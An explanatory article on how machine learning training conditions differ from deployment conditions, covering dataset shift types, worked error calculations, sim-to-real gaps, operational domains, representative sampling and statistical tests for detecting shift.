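# Making training conditions representative of deployment and documenting the gap

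## How training conditions can differ from deployment conditions

A machine learning system's training conditions are the data or interactive environment it learns from, including how developers prepare the data. Its deployment conditions are the inputs, users, equipment, tools and surroundings it encounters when it does the real task. The two always differ somewhere. For example, a clinic may buy a new scanner after developers have collected the training images, or a robot's battery may sag under load in a way that its simulator left out. These differences, known or unknown, make up the gap between training and deployment. Many are harmless, but others cause a system that did well in the laboratory to fail in use, and the laboratory results may show no sign of the problem.

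Machine learning theory mostly assumes that the data a system learns from represent what it will encounter later ("represent" has several competing meanings). Ackerman, Barash and colleagues (2022) call this the theory's fundamental assumption in *Theory and Practice of Quality Assurance for Machine Learning Systems*. They give the example of a model that learns to pick out human faces from pictures of people and animals, which shouldn't be expected to handle a picture of a car.

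### What a measured error rate covers

To measure a model's error, developers usually hold back some examples with known answers, run the model on them and count the mistakes. The resulting error rate is an average over those examples, so it holds for other data only to the extent that the other data resemble them.

Each example pairs an input x, such as a photograph, with its correct answer y. The training distribution, p_train(x, y), gives the frequency of each pair in the source of the training data. The deployment distribution, p_deploy(x, y), gives the frequency of each pair in the real task. A model's expected error under either distribution is the probability that its answer differs from y for a pair drawn at random from that distribution. A model therefore has two expected errors, and testing it on examples held back at random from the training data estimates only the one under p_train.

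*Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (Gruber, Schenk and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes testing from deployment, though much of the literature treats them as the same. A random split of one dataset gives two halves with the same distribution by construction, so a good score on the second half is no evidence of how the model will perform on a different population. In deployment, the correct answers are also typically unavailable when the model makes a prediction, so nobody can simply count the mistakes.

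### Covariate, label and concept shift

A joint distribution over inputs x and answers y can be factored in two ways. One is p(x) × p(y | x), the frequency of each input times the probability of each answer given that input. The other is p(y) × p(x | y), the frequency of each answer times the probability of each input given that answer. The usual names for the kinds of shift depend on which factor changes. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) gives the formal definitions, taken from *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012).

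In covariate shift, the mix of inputs, p(x), changes between training and deployment, but the correct answer for a given input, described by p(y | x), stays the same. For example, a speech recogniser trained on recordings from quiet rooms might be used on busy streets, where the background noise is different but the correct transcript for any given recording is unchanged.

Label shift occurs when the frequency of the labels, p(y), changes but the distribution of inputs for each label, p(x | y), stays the same. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) gives the example of an outbreak, in which more people have the disease but its symptoms are unchanged. To use made-up numbers, suppose 1% of patients have the disease, and 80% of the sick and 10% of the healthy have a fever. A patient with a fever then has about a 7.5% chance of having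 the disease. If the outbreak raises the share of sick patients to 10%, that chance rises to 47%, but a diagnostic model fitted before the outbreak will still estimate it at about 7.5%.

Concept shift means that the correct answer for the same input changes. For example, a customer who once wanted a shop's newsletter may consider it spam a year later. Gruber and colleagues give another example, in which statistical institutes sort people's descriptions of their jobs into official categories. Experts from different institutes chose the same category for 57% of jobs, while two experts from the same institute agreed on about 71% or 84%, depending on the institute. A model trained on one institute's labels will therefore be wrong more often by another's standards, even on identical text.

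The outbreak also changed p(y | x), so label shift and concept shift can affect a model in similar ways, but correcting them requires different knowledge. *Shift Happens* (2021) explains that Bayes' theorem corrects the predictions under label shift once the new frequency of each answer is available. Concept shift is generally hard to adapt to because the relation between input and answer has changed in an unknown way.

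Covariate shift and label shift can also occur together. Gruber and colleagues describe a photographer who trains an animal classifier on pictures from European cities, including some of elephants and giraffes in zoos, and then uses it on safari. The mix of photographs and the mix of species both change, but the correct label for a picture of a giraffe is still "giraffe". The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) notes that the covariate shift and label shift assumptions can both hold when the input fully determines the label. With unlimited training data, the new mix would not be a problem. With real data, the photographer should expect more mistakes on species that were rare in training. If the training set had no zebras, recognizing them would be a separate problem.

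When deployment data has no labels, the data alone cannot distinguish covariate shift from label shift, according to *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023). *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018) states that correcting for a change in the joint distribution is impossible without some assumption about how the distribution changes. That assumption has to come from knowledge of how the world produces the data. For example, diseases cause symptoms, so label shift is a sensible first guess in diagnosis.

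Real gaps tend to combine more than one kind of shift. In one exercise, Ackerman and colleagues ask whether a self-driving car trained on Tokyo traffic can drive in large European cities, as its manufacturer claims. The streets look different, which is covariate shift. People in most of Europe also drive on the right instead of the left, so the same view of two empty lanes calls for a different action, which is concept shift.

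### A worked example: the parcel classifier

In this invented example, a classifier identifies damaged parcels in photographs. Its training set has 9,000 bright photographs and 1,000 dim ones, but dim photographs are far more common in deployment. On images held back from training, the model misclassifies 2% of bright photographs and 15% of dim ones.

| | Share in training | Share in deployment | Error rate |
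|---|---|---|---|
| Bright images | 90% | 60% | 2% |
| Dim images | 10% | 40% | 15% |

The expected error is the average of the two error rates, weighted by how often each kind of image occurs:

- Training mix: 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 15% = 3.3%
- Deployment mix: 0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 15% = 7.2%

The error rate more than doubles, although the model has not changed. In deployment, it misjudges 720 of 10,000 parcels, and 600 of those mistakes come from dim photographs. This is covariate shift, because the lighting changes the mix of images but not what counts as "damaged".

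The increase of 3.9 percentage points is the 30-point rise in the share of dim images multiplied by the 13-point gap in error between dim and bright images. If either were zero, the overall error would not change. A modest change in the mix of inputs can therefore raise the error more for a model that handles one kind poorly than a large change would for a model that handles both kinds equally well.

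The table does not show why dim images are harder. The model may have had too few of them to learn from, in which case more dim images would help. Or dents may not be visible in poor light, in which case more images of the same kind would not help and the lighting would have to be improved. The calculation also assumes that dim photographs in deployment resemble those in the training set. If they are darker or come from another camera, the 15% and 7.2% figures no longer hold.

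### Fixed datasets and interactive environments

The classifier's output for one parcel doesn't affect the next photograph, although over months it might affect later ones if packers change their habits to suit the machine. Its training images are a fixed dataset, and one mistake in use doesn't lead to another. In an interactive environment such as driving, the system's own actions help determine its next input, an arrangement engineers call a closed loop. If a self-driving car steers slightly wide, the next camera frame shows the road from slightly too far out, and the car has to steer from there.

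Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, analyzed how this affects a system that learns by copying an expert's recorded actions. Suppose the system picks the wrong action with probability ε in situations the expert encountered, and a task takes T steps. If its actions didn't affect later situations, it would make Tε mistakes on average. But a first mistake may lead to a situation missing from its training data, and in the worst case it then gets every remaining step wrong. The first mistake can happen at any of T steps and lead to up to T more, so the expected total can grow with the square of T.

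In their follow-up, *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) put the upper bound at T²ε, for T steps and an error rate of ε, and give examples that grow at that rate. One is a sequence prediction task in which the model receives the correct previous item as input during training but must rely on its own previous output in use. With an error rate of 0.1% and a sequence of 100 steps, their formula for this task gives about 4.7 expected mistakes, compared with 0.1 for 100 independent predictions.

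Researchers disagree about how often things go this badly. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, prove that the number of demonstrations a copying system needs can be independent of the task's length. Their conditions include a particular training objective, a cap on the total reward, and a model able to represent the expert's behaviour exactly. In a simulated walking task of 50 to 500 steps, they found that error did not grow with length. But in the experiments in *To Distill or Decide?* (2025), where learners observe only part of their surroundings, the results for plain copying depend strongly on length.

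The theoretical results are more worrying for robots. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) study actions that vary smoothly, like a steering angle, rather than choices from a list. They show that for simple, smooth controllers, the ratio of the error in use to the error on the expert's data can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even in a system that would settle down if left alone. They also show that plain copying largely avoids this problem when the demonstrations are spread widely enough over the possible situations.

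So T²ε is a worst case and should not be used as a forecast. In practice, though, error on recorded data can still be a poor guide to how a learner performs when its own actions affect what it sees next. In the driving example in *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021), a learner copies the expert well on held-back data but drifts away from the expert once it drives, because it never learned how to recover. Ross and colleagues' remedy, DAgger, runs the learner, has the expert supply the right action for each situation the learner reached, and continues training on the enlarged dataset. If the expert could get back on course within a few steps of any mistake, the total error then grows roughly in proportion to T instead of T².

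### Simulation and the sim-to-real gap

Training a car or robot by trial and error on a real street is slow and dangerous, so developers often use a simulated environment instead. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) divides a simulation into a model of how the world changes after each action and a model of what the sensors register. Both are simplified approximations of the real world.

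The sim-to-real gap is the loss of performance when a system trained or tested in simulation is used in the real world. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, express it as a system's score in simulation minus its score in reality on the same measure. A robot arm that grasps 95% of objects in simulation and 70% in the real world has a gap of 25 percentage points.

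Authors use "gap" for different quantities, so readers have to check which one is meant. Aljalbout and colleagues call the difference in results the "performance gap" and the differences between the two environments the "reality gap". *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) uses "simulation-to-reality gap" for the differences between the environments. The two gaps can differ in size. A controller that tolerates a range of friction will work on a real floor even if the simulator had the friction wrong, which is why Aljalbout and colleagues consider an exact replica unnecessary, as well as unattainable. Conversely, a system can score well in simulation by exploiting an error in the physics, a skill that is useless in the real environment.

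Lambertenghi and colleagues describe two ways a simulator can mislead testers. If it is gentler than reality, it creates false confidence, because failures that will occur on the road never appear in the test. It can also raise false alarms, so that engineers spend time on faults that exist only in the simulation. Errors can lie in how the simulator defines success as well as in its physics. *Physical AI* (2026) describes a simulator that counts a part as correctly inserted once it reaches the right depth, even though the part would not hold in a real fixture. A robot trained this way learns the wrong task, and better friction values will not correct that.

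Liu and colleagues extend the idea to language model agents, which act through software tools. Here the simulated world is a set of practice tasks, often with English-speaking users and tools that always respond. In one set of their results, the error rate of GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, rose from 13.5% with English requests to 28.5% with Chinese ones. Models in the study often understood the request and chose the right tool, but filled in its fields in the user's language when the tool accepted only English.

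### Where the terms come from, and the order of work

Three fields independently supplied most of this vocabulary. Survey statisticians have long studied how a sample can misrepresent the population behind it. Their Total Survey Error framework, which Gruber and colleagues recommend for machine learning data, covers errors in who or what enters the data and errors in what the data record about them. "Covariate shift" goes back to a 2000 paper by Shimodaira. *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (Quiñonero-Candela et al., 2009) gathered the early research, and Moreno-Torres and colleagues tried to standardize the terms three years later, with limited success. Label shift is still also called "prior probability shift", "target shift" and "global drift". Robotics contributed "reality gap" and "sim-to-real".

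A team first describes the deployment conditions in writing so that it can compare the training conditions with them. It then measures how far the two differ. It tries to narrow the gap only after measuring it, because new lamps, more dim photographs and a corrected simulator each solve a different problem. Tests in conditions close to real use show how much of the gap remains. The team then has to judge which of the remaining differences could cause failures, and it documents them for the people who will run the system or decide whether to trust it.

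## Describing deployment conditions and deciding what counts as representative

A system's operational domain is a written description of the conditions in which it should work. It lists what varies in use, gives each item a range and an expected frequency, and states what is out of scope.

### Listing what varies

The *Machine Learning Quality Management Guideline*, from Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST), recommends looking for relevant conditions in two ways. One is to start from possible failures and work back to the circumstances that would cause them, which can reveal a danger that hasn't occurred yet. The other is to search data collected in an early trial for circumstances in which performance changes, which can reveal a danger that nobody thought of.

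For the parcel classifier in the previous section, the list might begin like this, again with invented figures:

| What varies | Range | Expected share of photographs | Source of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Bright / dim | 60% / 40% | Two weeks of light readings |
| Camera | New / old model | 75% / 25% | Photo counts per camera |
| Packaging | Box / padded envelope / tube | 70% / 25% / 5% | Shipping records |
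| Season | Ordinary weeks / holiday peak | 80% / 20% | Last year's shipping records |
| Staff | Permanent / temporary | 90% / 10% | Staff rota |

A language model agent's deployment conditions include the tasks people give it, the languages they write in, the tools it can call, and what those tools return when they fail. GPT-5's trouble with Chinese requests shows why the languages should be included.

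The number of combinations grows quickly. The five rows above already give 48. AIST describes a model that forecasts a shop's sales from the day, weather, time of day, season and nearby events. Its categories give 1,400 combinations (the guideline's total of 700 leaves out the events), and AIST expects a real case to reach 10,000. Nobody can collect data for all of them, so AIST advises grouping the combinations coarsely and adding detail only where danger or poor performance is likely. The team can leave smaller differences to the learning process, which is one of the main reasons to use machine learning.

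The team also needs to know how often important combinations of conditions occur. Suppose packers report that the old camera's pictures rarely show dents in tubes when the light is dim. If light, camera and packaging varied independently, this combination would make up 40% × 25% × 5% = 0.5% of photographs. But if the warehouse ships all its tubes on the dimly lit night shift, the share is 1.25%. The percentages in the table would be the same in both cases, so the team has to count the photographs with this combination.

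Rarity alone is a poor reason to exclude something. In AIST's example, a system can reasonably ignore snow in summer but has to handle spring snow in the Tokyo area, even though the collected data may not include it. An exclusion also has to be enforced. If the parcel classifier can't reliably classify transparent packaging, someone has to remove those parcels before they reach the camera, or the system will classify them anyway.

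### Operational domains in driving and aviation

In driving, the operating conditions that a system's designers intended it for are usually called its "operational design domain". *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) takes this definition from the standard SAE J3016. For a camera model that reads traffic lights, AIST lists the colour of the light, day or night, and six kinds of weather, which makes 36 combinations, and warns that the list is incomplete. The data should also cover the different forms of traffic light in each prefecture, their heights and distances, and the roads around them, rather than come from a single city.

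The domain also determines which data are relevant. In *Sufficiency of training data*, Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson give the example of a dataset that contains only German road signs, which would be irrelevant to a system for UK roads. Adding more German signs wouldn't help.

*Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024) defines operating conditions separately for an aviation system and for its machine learning component. Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis wrote it as the final report of the MLEAP project for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). The "operational domain" covers the whole system, including its operating scenarios, limitations, assumptions and known risks. The "operational design domain" covers only the component and may need extra parameters. For example, "night" in the aircraft's operational domain might be expressed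 as a range of image brightness in the operational design domain of its camera model.

EASA defines a dataset as complete if it covers the entire operational design domain, to the extent that the project's data requirements specify. It defines a dataset as representative if its key characteristics have a similar distribution to the inputs in actual use. Both definitions apply to training, validation and test data. The MLEAP report points out that completeness and representativeness conflict, because a model can't learn rare cases properly unless developers amplify them, and amplifying them makes the dataset less like actual use.

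Some domains are much easier to check than others. One of MLEAP's test cases was ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for drones, in which a neural network replaces a large lookup table. The table already lists the inputs, so the domain is fully known. Another was a model that transcribes air traffic control speech, which varies too much in noise, accent and speaking rate for anyone to list every possible recording. The project's methods gave useful results on tables and images but not on speech. None of the methods measured completeness or representativeness directly, and experts had to interpret all the results. A team that reports a single "representativeness score" should therefore explain what it measures.

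### Where the frequencies come from

If an earlier version of the system is already in use, its logs are the obvious source of information about deployment conditions, but they only cover people who still use it. People whose accents a voice assistant often misrecognizes may stop using it, and the logs will then understate how common those accents are. Surveys can reach people who don't use the system, but those who reply may differ from those who don't.

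Existing datasets can be geographically skewed too. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022), in *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, cite a review of the US patient groups used to train clinical algorithms. In 71% of the studies, patients came from at least one of California, Massachusetts and New York, and 34 states contributed no patient groups.

Before deployment, a team can start with records of people doing the same task without the system, along with weather archives and equipment inventories. It can then run a pilot at a few sites. A small pilot will often miss rare conditions. If a condition occurs in 0.5% of uses, a pilot of 100 independent uses is more likely than not to miss it, and a pilot of 600 still has about a 5% chance of missing it.

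Ecologists have a similar problem when they count the species in a habitat. Delseny and colleagues describe the rarefaction curve ecologists use, which shows how the number of species found grows with sampling effort. Ecologists keep sampling until the curve levels off. A team could likewise keep collecting pilot logs until the number of distinct conditions levels off. However, a flat curve only applies to the places and times in the pilot, so a pilot in June would still miss the holiday peak.

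Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard suggest starting in shadow mode when the risks are high. The system makes predictions on real inputs, but nobody acts on them. This gives real frequencies for a system like the parcel classifier. It is less informative for a self-driving car, because a car in shadow mode never reaches the situations its own steering would have led to.

Some frequencies will still be guesses at launch. The team can record those as ranges and repeat its calculations at both ends. Delseny and colleagues conclude that the use of the model must be restricted if the domain itself isn't fully known. For the parcel classifier, that could mean starting with one warehouse and the new camera.

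### What "representative" can mean

Once a team has listed its deployment conditions, it has to decide how much data to collect for each. Aiming for "representative data" doesn't settle this, because people use the phrase to mean different things. Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, call the term a "suitcase word", one that packs several meanings together. They don't choose a best meaning, but they argue that people who use the term loosely talk past one another, and that the choice of meaning has practical and ethical consequences.

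In statistics, the argument over what counts as representative goes back to 1895, when the Norwegian statistician Anders Kiaer proposed to the International Statistical Institute that a sample could be used instead of counting everyone. He wanted an "approximate miniature" of the population and described two ways to get one. The first selected people by an arbitrary rule, such as the first letter of their surname, so that nobody could favour a particular group. The second used census data to choose districts that matched the country's main industries and geography.

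Chasalow and Levy explain why no sample can be a perfect miniature of the population, matching it on every variable at once. Nobody can check every variable, and the match would also have to hold for every combination of variables. Also, if the population contains a perfect miniature, that miniature should contain a smaller one, and so on until the sample is too small to represent anything. A claim that data are "representative" is therefore incomplete without the variables on which they match the population.

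The most common precise meaning is proportional representativeness, in which conditions occur in the data as often as they do in deployment. Delseny and colleagues define a representative sample this way, as does EASA. The main alternative is coverage, in which every relevant condition occurs often enough to learn from and test on, whatever its share in deployment. Different authors use different names for these two ideas:

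| | Same frequencies as deployment | Every relevant condition included |
|---|---|---|
| EASA | Representativeness | Completeness |
| AIST | Uniformity | Coverage |
| Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard | Reflection | Coverage |

People who build datasets mostly take "representative" to mean coverage. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard examined 140 papers that introduced datasets at two machine learning conferences in 2021. At one conference, 61% of the papers described their data in terms of coverage and 14% in terms of proportional representativeness. At the other, the figures were 84% and 31%, and a paper could use more than one meaning. Twelve of the 140 papers claimed that their data were representative without justifying the claim.

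A third meaning of "representative" is fit for a stated purpose. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard recommend judging whether data are good enough for a particular aim and avoiding general claims of representativeness. AIST shows how the purpose can decide between the other two meanings. Tokyo has one or two snowy days a year. A self-driving car that operates all year needs plenty of snowy images, and collecting 360 times as many images of other weather to keep the proportions right would be excessive, so coverage should take priority. But if a Tokyo shop trains its sales-forecasting model heavily on those one or two days, forecasts for the rest of the year may get worse and the shop may earn less, so proportional data are the better choice.

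### A comparison on US census data

Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard turn these meanings into three measurable concepts. A sample is a *reflection* of the population if the two have the same distribution, which a team can check by comparing averages or whole distributions. It has *coverage* if it is diverse. An individual example, such as the average member of a cluster, can also serve as a *representative* of its group, and a team can then measure how far the other members are from it.

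One measure of diversity is entropy, −Σ sᵢ ln sᵢ, where sᵢ is the share of the sample in category i. The parcel classifier's original training set, with 90% bright images and 10% dim ones, has an entropy of 0.33. An even split would have 0.69, the maximum for two categories. Entropy covers only the categories someone has defined, so a high value doesn't show that the list of conditions is complete.

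To compare reflection and coverage, they used 2018 US census data to predict the logarithm of people's income from nine characteristics, including age, education, race and hours worked. They drew samples of 31,306 working Californians, fitted a linear regression to each sample, and tested it on 39,133 other Californians, repeating this five times. For the proportional samples, they divided people into 54 groups by age, sex and race and drew from each group in proportion to its size. For the main coverage samples, they were more likely to select people who differed more from their nearest neighbours in the data.

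Within California, the proportional model had a lower mean squared error than the coverage model (0.79 compared with 0.83) and almost matched a model trained on five times as much data. When the researchers applied both models to the other 49 states and Puerto Rico, the coverage model did better in 41 of the 50 and reduced the error by 4% on average. They found the same pattern when they trained on Massachusetts instead.

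The coverage model also reduced the disparity between White and Native American people from 0.24 to 0.16 on a measure of how far predicted incomes depend on group membership. This measure doesn't track accuracy, so a team that cares about errors for a small group should measure those errors directly.

The results support coverage sampling when the deployment population may differ from the population the data came from, and proportional sampling when it won't. The size of the effect may not carry over to other systems. A linear model with nine inputs has to trade accuracy on some kinds of people for accuracy on others, while a more flexible model might fit both common and unusual cases well. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard also warn that this kind of coverage sampling finds a minority group only if its members differ from the majority in the measured inputs.

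### How much training data each group needs

Developers can choose a condition's share of the training data to minimize overall error, rather than using its natural share or an equal one. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021) studied this choice in *Representation Matters*, weighting each group's error by its share of deployment. Under their model, a group that accounts for 1% of uses should usually make up more than 1% of the training data.

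They assume that the error for group g is roughly

σ² / n_gᵖ + τ² / n^q + δ

where n_g is the number of training examples from that group and n is the total. The first term is the error that only the group's own examples can reduce, the second is the error that examples from any group reduce, and δ is the error that remains however much data there is. The exponents p and q set how fast the error falls.

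If n is fixed, the mix of groups affects only the first term. Each new example from a group helps less than the one before. So when each group's share of the training data matches its share in deployment, another example from a small group reduces that group's error much more than another example from a large group reduces the large group's error. This more than makes up for the small group's low weight in the average. Overall error is lowest when each n_g is proportional to (γσ²)^(1/(p+1)), where γ is the group's share in deployment.

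With p = 1 and the same σ for every group, the training shares are proportional to the square roots of the deployment shares. If there are two groups and the smaller makes up 10% of uses, it should get √0.1 / (√0.1 + √0.9) = 25% of the training data. If it makes up 0.5% of uses, it should get 6.6%. With p = 0.5, which is close to what Rolf and colleagues estimated for one image dataset, the two figures drop to 19% and just under 3%, still well above the deployment shares. But the formula requires p to be the same for every group, and estimates of p from real data often differed between groups.

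Their experiments are therefore a better guide than the exact formula. They used five datasets of images, book reviews, online course records and census data, and varied each group's share of a fixed-size training set. Overall error hardly changed across the middle of the range, but the errors for individual groups could change a lot. At the extremes, overall error could rise. In one task, the model classified pictures of animals and vehicles by whether they move by air or land, and overall error rose sharply when animals made up less than 10% or more than 80% of the training images. A team can therefore often add examples of a group the model handles poorly without raising average error much.

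A cheaper option is to give the existing examples of a small group more weight during training. In these experiments, this helped most when the group had a very small share of the data, but it helped less than a better mix of data would have. On the book reviews, it increased the error.

Rolf and colleagues also tested whether a pilot sample could reveal the right mix in advance. They fitted error curves to 5,000 book reviews from two genres and used them to choose the mix for a new training set, aiming for the lowest error on the worse-off genre. On average, this worked better than proportional or equal shares, without raising the overall error. But across ten different pilots, the recommended share of one genre in a new set of 40,000 reviews ranged from almost nothing to 82%. A pilot can indicate which group needs more data, but the exact share it suggests is unreliable.

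### Testing a rare condition

A rare condition may also have too few test cases to measure its error. Suppose the parcel team has retrained its classifier, which now has an error rate of 3% on most parcels but 15% on tubes that the old camera photographs in dim light. These tubes make up 0.5% of uses.

A proportional test set of 10,000 photographs would contain about 50 of them. The standard error of an error rate e measured on m independent cases is √(e(1 − e)/m). For an error rate of 15%, that is √(0.15 × 0.85 / 50), or about 5 percentage points. A typical 95% range would run from about 5% to 25%, so the team couldn't tell a minor weakness from a serious one. If the team deliberately collects 1,000 such photographs, the standard error falls to about 1.1 points and the range narrows to roughly 13% to 17%.

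This works only if the cases are independent. A thousand photographs of the same twenty tubes, all taken on one night, would give much less information than the formula implies.

The deliberate collection distorts the overall error rate, however. In a test set of 9,000 other photographs and 1,000 of the difficult tubes, the classifier makes about 270 + 150 = 420 mistakes, an apparent error rate of 4.2%. To estimate the error in deployment, the team has to weight each condition's error by its real frequency:

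0.995 × 3% + 0.005 × 15% = 3.06%

Importance weights make the same correction at the level of single photographs. Jerzy Neyman supplied the justification in 1934. As Chasalow and Levy explain, he treated representativeness as a property of the sampling method rather than of the sample. The method can give some members of the population a higher chance of selection than others, as long as those chances are known and the analysis corrects for them.

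The extra tubes reduce precision very little. The standard error of the overall figure is about 0.18 points with the deliberate sample and 0.17 with the proportional one. Coverage is therefore usually the better choice for a test set, if the team knows the real frequencies. If the difficult tubes actually made up 5% of uses, the overall error would be 3.6%.

Reweighting works for an error rate because an error rate is an average over cases. Rolf and colleagues point out that reweighting doesn't work for some other measures, such as the area under the ROC curve, a common score in medicine for how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones. That score also depends on comparisons between cases from different groups.

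The overall error should never be the only result reported. If the error on the difficult tubes doubled to 30%, the overall error would rise by less than 0.1 percentage points, and nobody would notice.

### When the population is unknown

All of this assumes that the team knows how often each condition occurs. Without that knowledge, it has nothing to compare its sample with. Delseny and colleagues state that it is impossible to demonstrate that a sample is representative if the population's distribution is unknown.

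Random sampling partly avoids this problem. The statistician Margaret Hogg, whom Chasalow and Levy quote, argued that only a random sample allows conclusions about variables that nobody can check. In the census experiment, for example, the proportional samples closely matched the full data on hours worked, although the researchers had balanced them only on age, sex and race. Random selection within the groups made the samples representative on other variables too, apart from chance error. But a team can only sample at random from a population it can access, and the real uses don't exist before deployment.

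Delseny and colleagues recommend designing a sampling plan in three steps. The team first defines the question, the population and the quality it needs, based on the operational domain. It then chooses a sampling method, which may be random or rely on expert judgement. Finally, it estimates the errors the plan could produce, including human mistakes and systematic bias, and rejects the plan if they are too large, though passing this check doesn't prove that the plan is good.

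How well a team can sample deployment conditions by known factors depends on the domain. Delseny and colleagues describe a set of nearly 90,000 mammograms, all of the same part of the body and taken under a strict procedure. The images differ mainly because of known factors such as age, genetics and body size, so a team can sample by those factors. For video of open streets, they consider the same approach futile unless the team severely restricts the domain. Comparing new inputs with the training data can reveal gaps, but it can't show that the data is complete.

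Their working group also disagreed about which data must be representative. One proposal, which they describe as very controversial, was to require only the test set to be representative, because developers demonstrate performance on it. The objection is that a team might then find problems in the training data late, when they are expensive to fix, and would lose one level of checking. EASA's definitions cover the training data as well. AIST accepts that training and testing may call for different mixes. The calculations above support this, because the best training mix depends on how quickly the model learns each condition, and the best test mix depends on how precisely the team needs to know each error rate.

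## Measuring the difference between training data and deployment data

To measure how far its training data differ from deployment data, a team needs a sample of training inputs and a sample of inputs from real use, which a pilot or a system in shadow mode can supply. The team has to prepare both samples the same way, or the tests may pick up a difference in file format instead of a difference in the conditions the data describe. The cheapest measurements use only the inputs. Those described later in this section also need correct answers for some deployment inputs, which usually means paying people to label them.

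### Comparing one factor at a time

The parcel team can start by comparing lighting. Dim photographs make up 10% of its training set and 40% of the photographs in deployment. For categories like these, a chi-squared test gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if both samples came from the same distribution. For a measured quantity such as average brightness, the usual test is Kolmogorov-Smirnov. At each brightness level, it compares the share of each sample that is darker than that level, and its statistic is the largest difference between the two shares. If 10% of training photographs and 40% of deployment photographs are darker than some level, the statistic is at least 0.3.

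Testing many factors produces false alarms. With 20 independent factors and a 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each p-value would have to be below 0.25%.

A difference can have a small p-value and still not matter. Suppose each sample has 100,000 photographs, and 10% are dim in one and 10.5% in the other. The p-value is about 0.0002. But if the classifier's error is only 13 percentage points higher on dim images than on bright ones, the change adds less than 0.07 points to its overall error.

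Testing one factor at a time also misses changes in how factors combine, such as when the warehouse in the previous section ships all its tubes on the dimly lit night shift.

### Testing all the inputs together

A multivariate two-sample test compares whole inputs. A common one uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which starts from a similarity function k. The function is close to 1 for two nearly identical inputs and close to 0 for two very different ones. Then

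MMD² = (average k within the training sample) + (average k within the deployment sample) − 2 × (average k between the samples)

If both samples come from the same distribution, a training photograph resembles a deployment photograph about as much as it resembles another training photograph, so the measured difference between the samples is close to zero. To get a p-value, the team pools the samples, splits the pool at random many times, and counts how often a random split gives a difference at least as large as the one between the original samples.

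Comparing raw pixels works badly because moving a parcel slightly in the frame changes thousands of them. Teams therefore usually compress each image into a short list of numbers first, such as the probabilities that the deployed model assigns to each answer.

### Training a classifier to tell the samples apart

The team can also train a second model, a domain classifier, to predict whether an input came from the training sample or the deployment sample. The team pools equal numbers of inputs from each, trains the classifier on half of the pool, and measures its accuracy on the other half. If the two samples have the same distribution, the accuracy should be close to 50%.

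How high it can go depends on the total variation distance between the two distributions. For categories, this is half the sum of the absolute differences between their shares:

½ × (|0.9 − 0.6| + |0.1 − 0.4|) = 0.3

The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. If the parcel photographs differ only in their mix of light, the best strategy is to guess "training" for every bright photograph and "deployment" for every dim one. This is right for 90% of the training photographs and 40% of the deployment photographs, so its accuracy on a balanced sample is 65%. In general, the best possible accuracy is ½ + ½ × the distance. A real classifier may do worse than the best one, so its accuracy gives only a lower limit on the distance. For example, an accuracy of 60% implies a distance of at least 0.2, apart from sampling error.

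*Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) credits the classifier two-sample test to Lopez-Paz and Oquab, and also applies it to a model's predictions instead of its inputs. *MLHOps* (2023) reports that classifier methods have worked on chest X-rays, retinal images and histology slides.

A domain classifier also helps show what has changed, because the team can look at the photographs it most confidently assigns to deployment. These may be dim, or they may share only a date stamp that the new camera prints in the corner. In the second case, the classifier could reach 100% accuracy by detecting a difference that has no effect on the parcel model.

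### How many inputs the tests need

In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared these methods on two standard image datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs of objects). They simulated ten kinds of shift, including noise, rotation and the removal of images from one class, and varied how many images each shift affected. They gave each method between 10 and 10,000 images, set the significance level at 5%, and averaged the results over five random splits of the data.

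| Method | 10 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate tests on raw pixels | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Separate tests on the model's output probabilities | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| MMD on compressed images | 20% | 43% | 61% | not run |
| Domain classifier | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

The percentages are average detection rates. The model's own outputs worked best overall, which is convenient because every classifier already produces them. The domain classifier needs many images because it trains on half of them.

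With 10,000 images, even the best method detected the weakest noise only 10% of the time. Shifts that affected only a tenth of the images were also hard to find, and for these Rabanser and colleagues suggest looking for unusual single images. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) also distinguishes testing a batch from scoring one input at a time. A batch test can detect that dim photographs have become more common, even if no single dim photograph is unusual, but the team has to wait for the batch to fill.

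The tests can also detect harmless shifts. Rabanser and colleagues found a highly significant difference between MNIST's original training and test sets, which most users treat as random samples from the same source. The sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right, and the difference appeared harmless to the model.

To tell harmful shifts from harmless ones, they suggest labelling the images that the domain classifier most confidently assigns to deployment and measuring the model's accuracy on them. In their experiments, this meant labelling between 0.1% and 1% of the images. These images may well be harder than average, so the result should be used as a warning and not as an estimate of the overall error.

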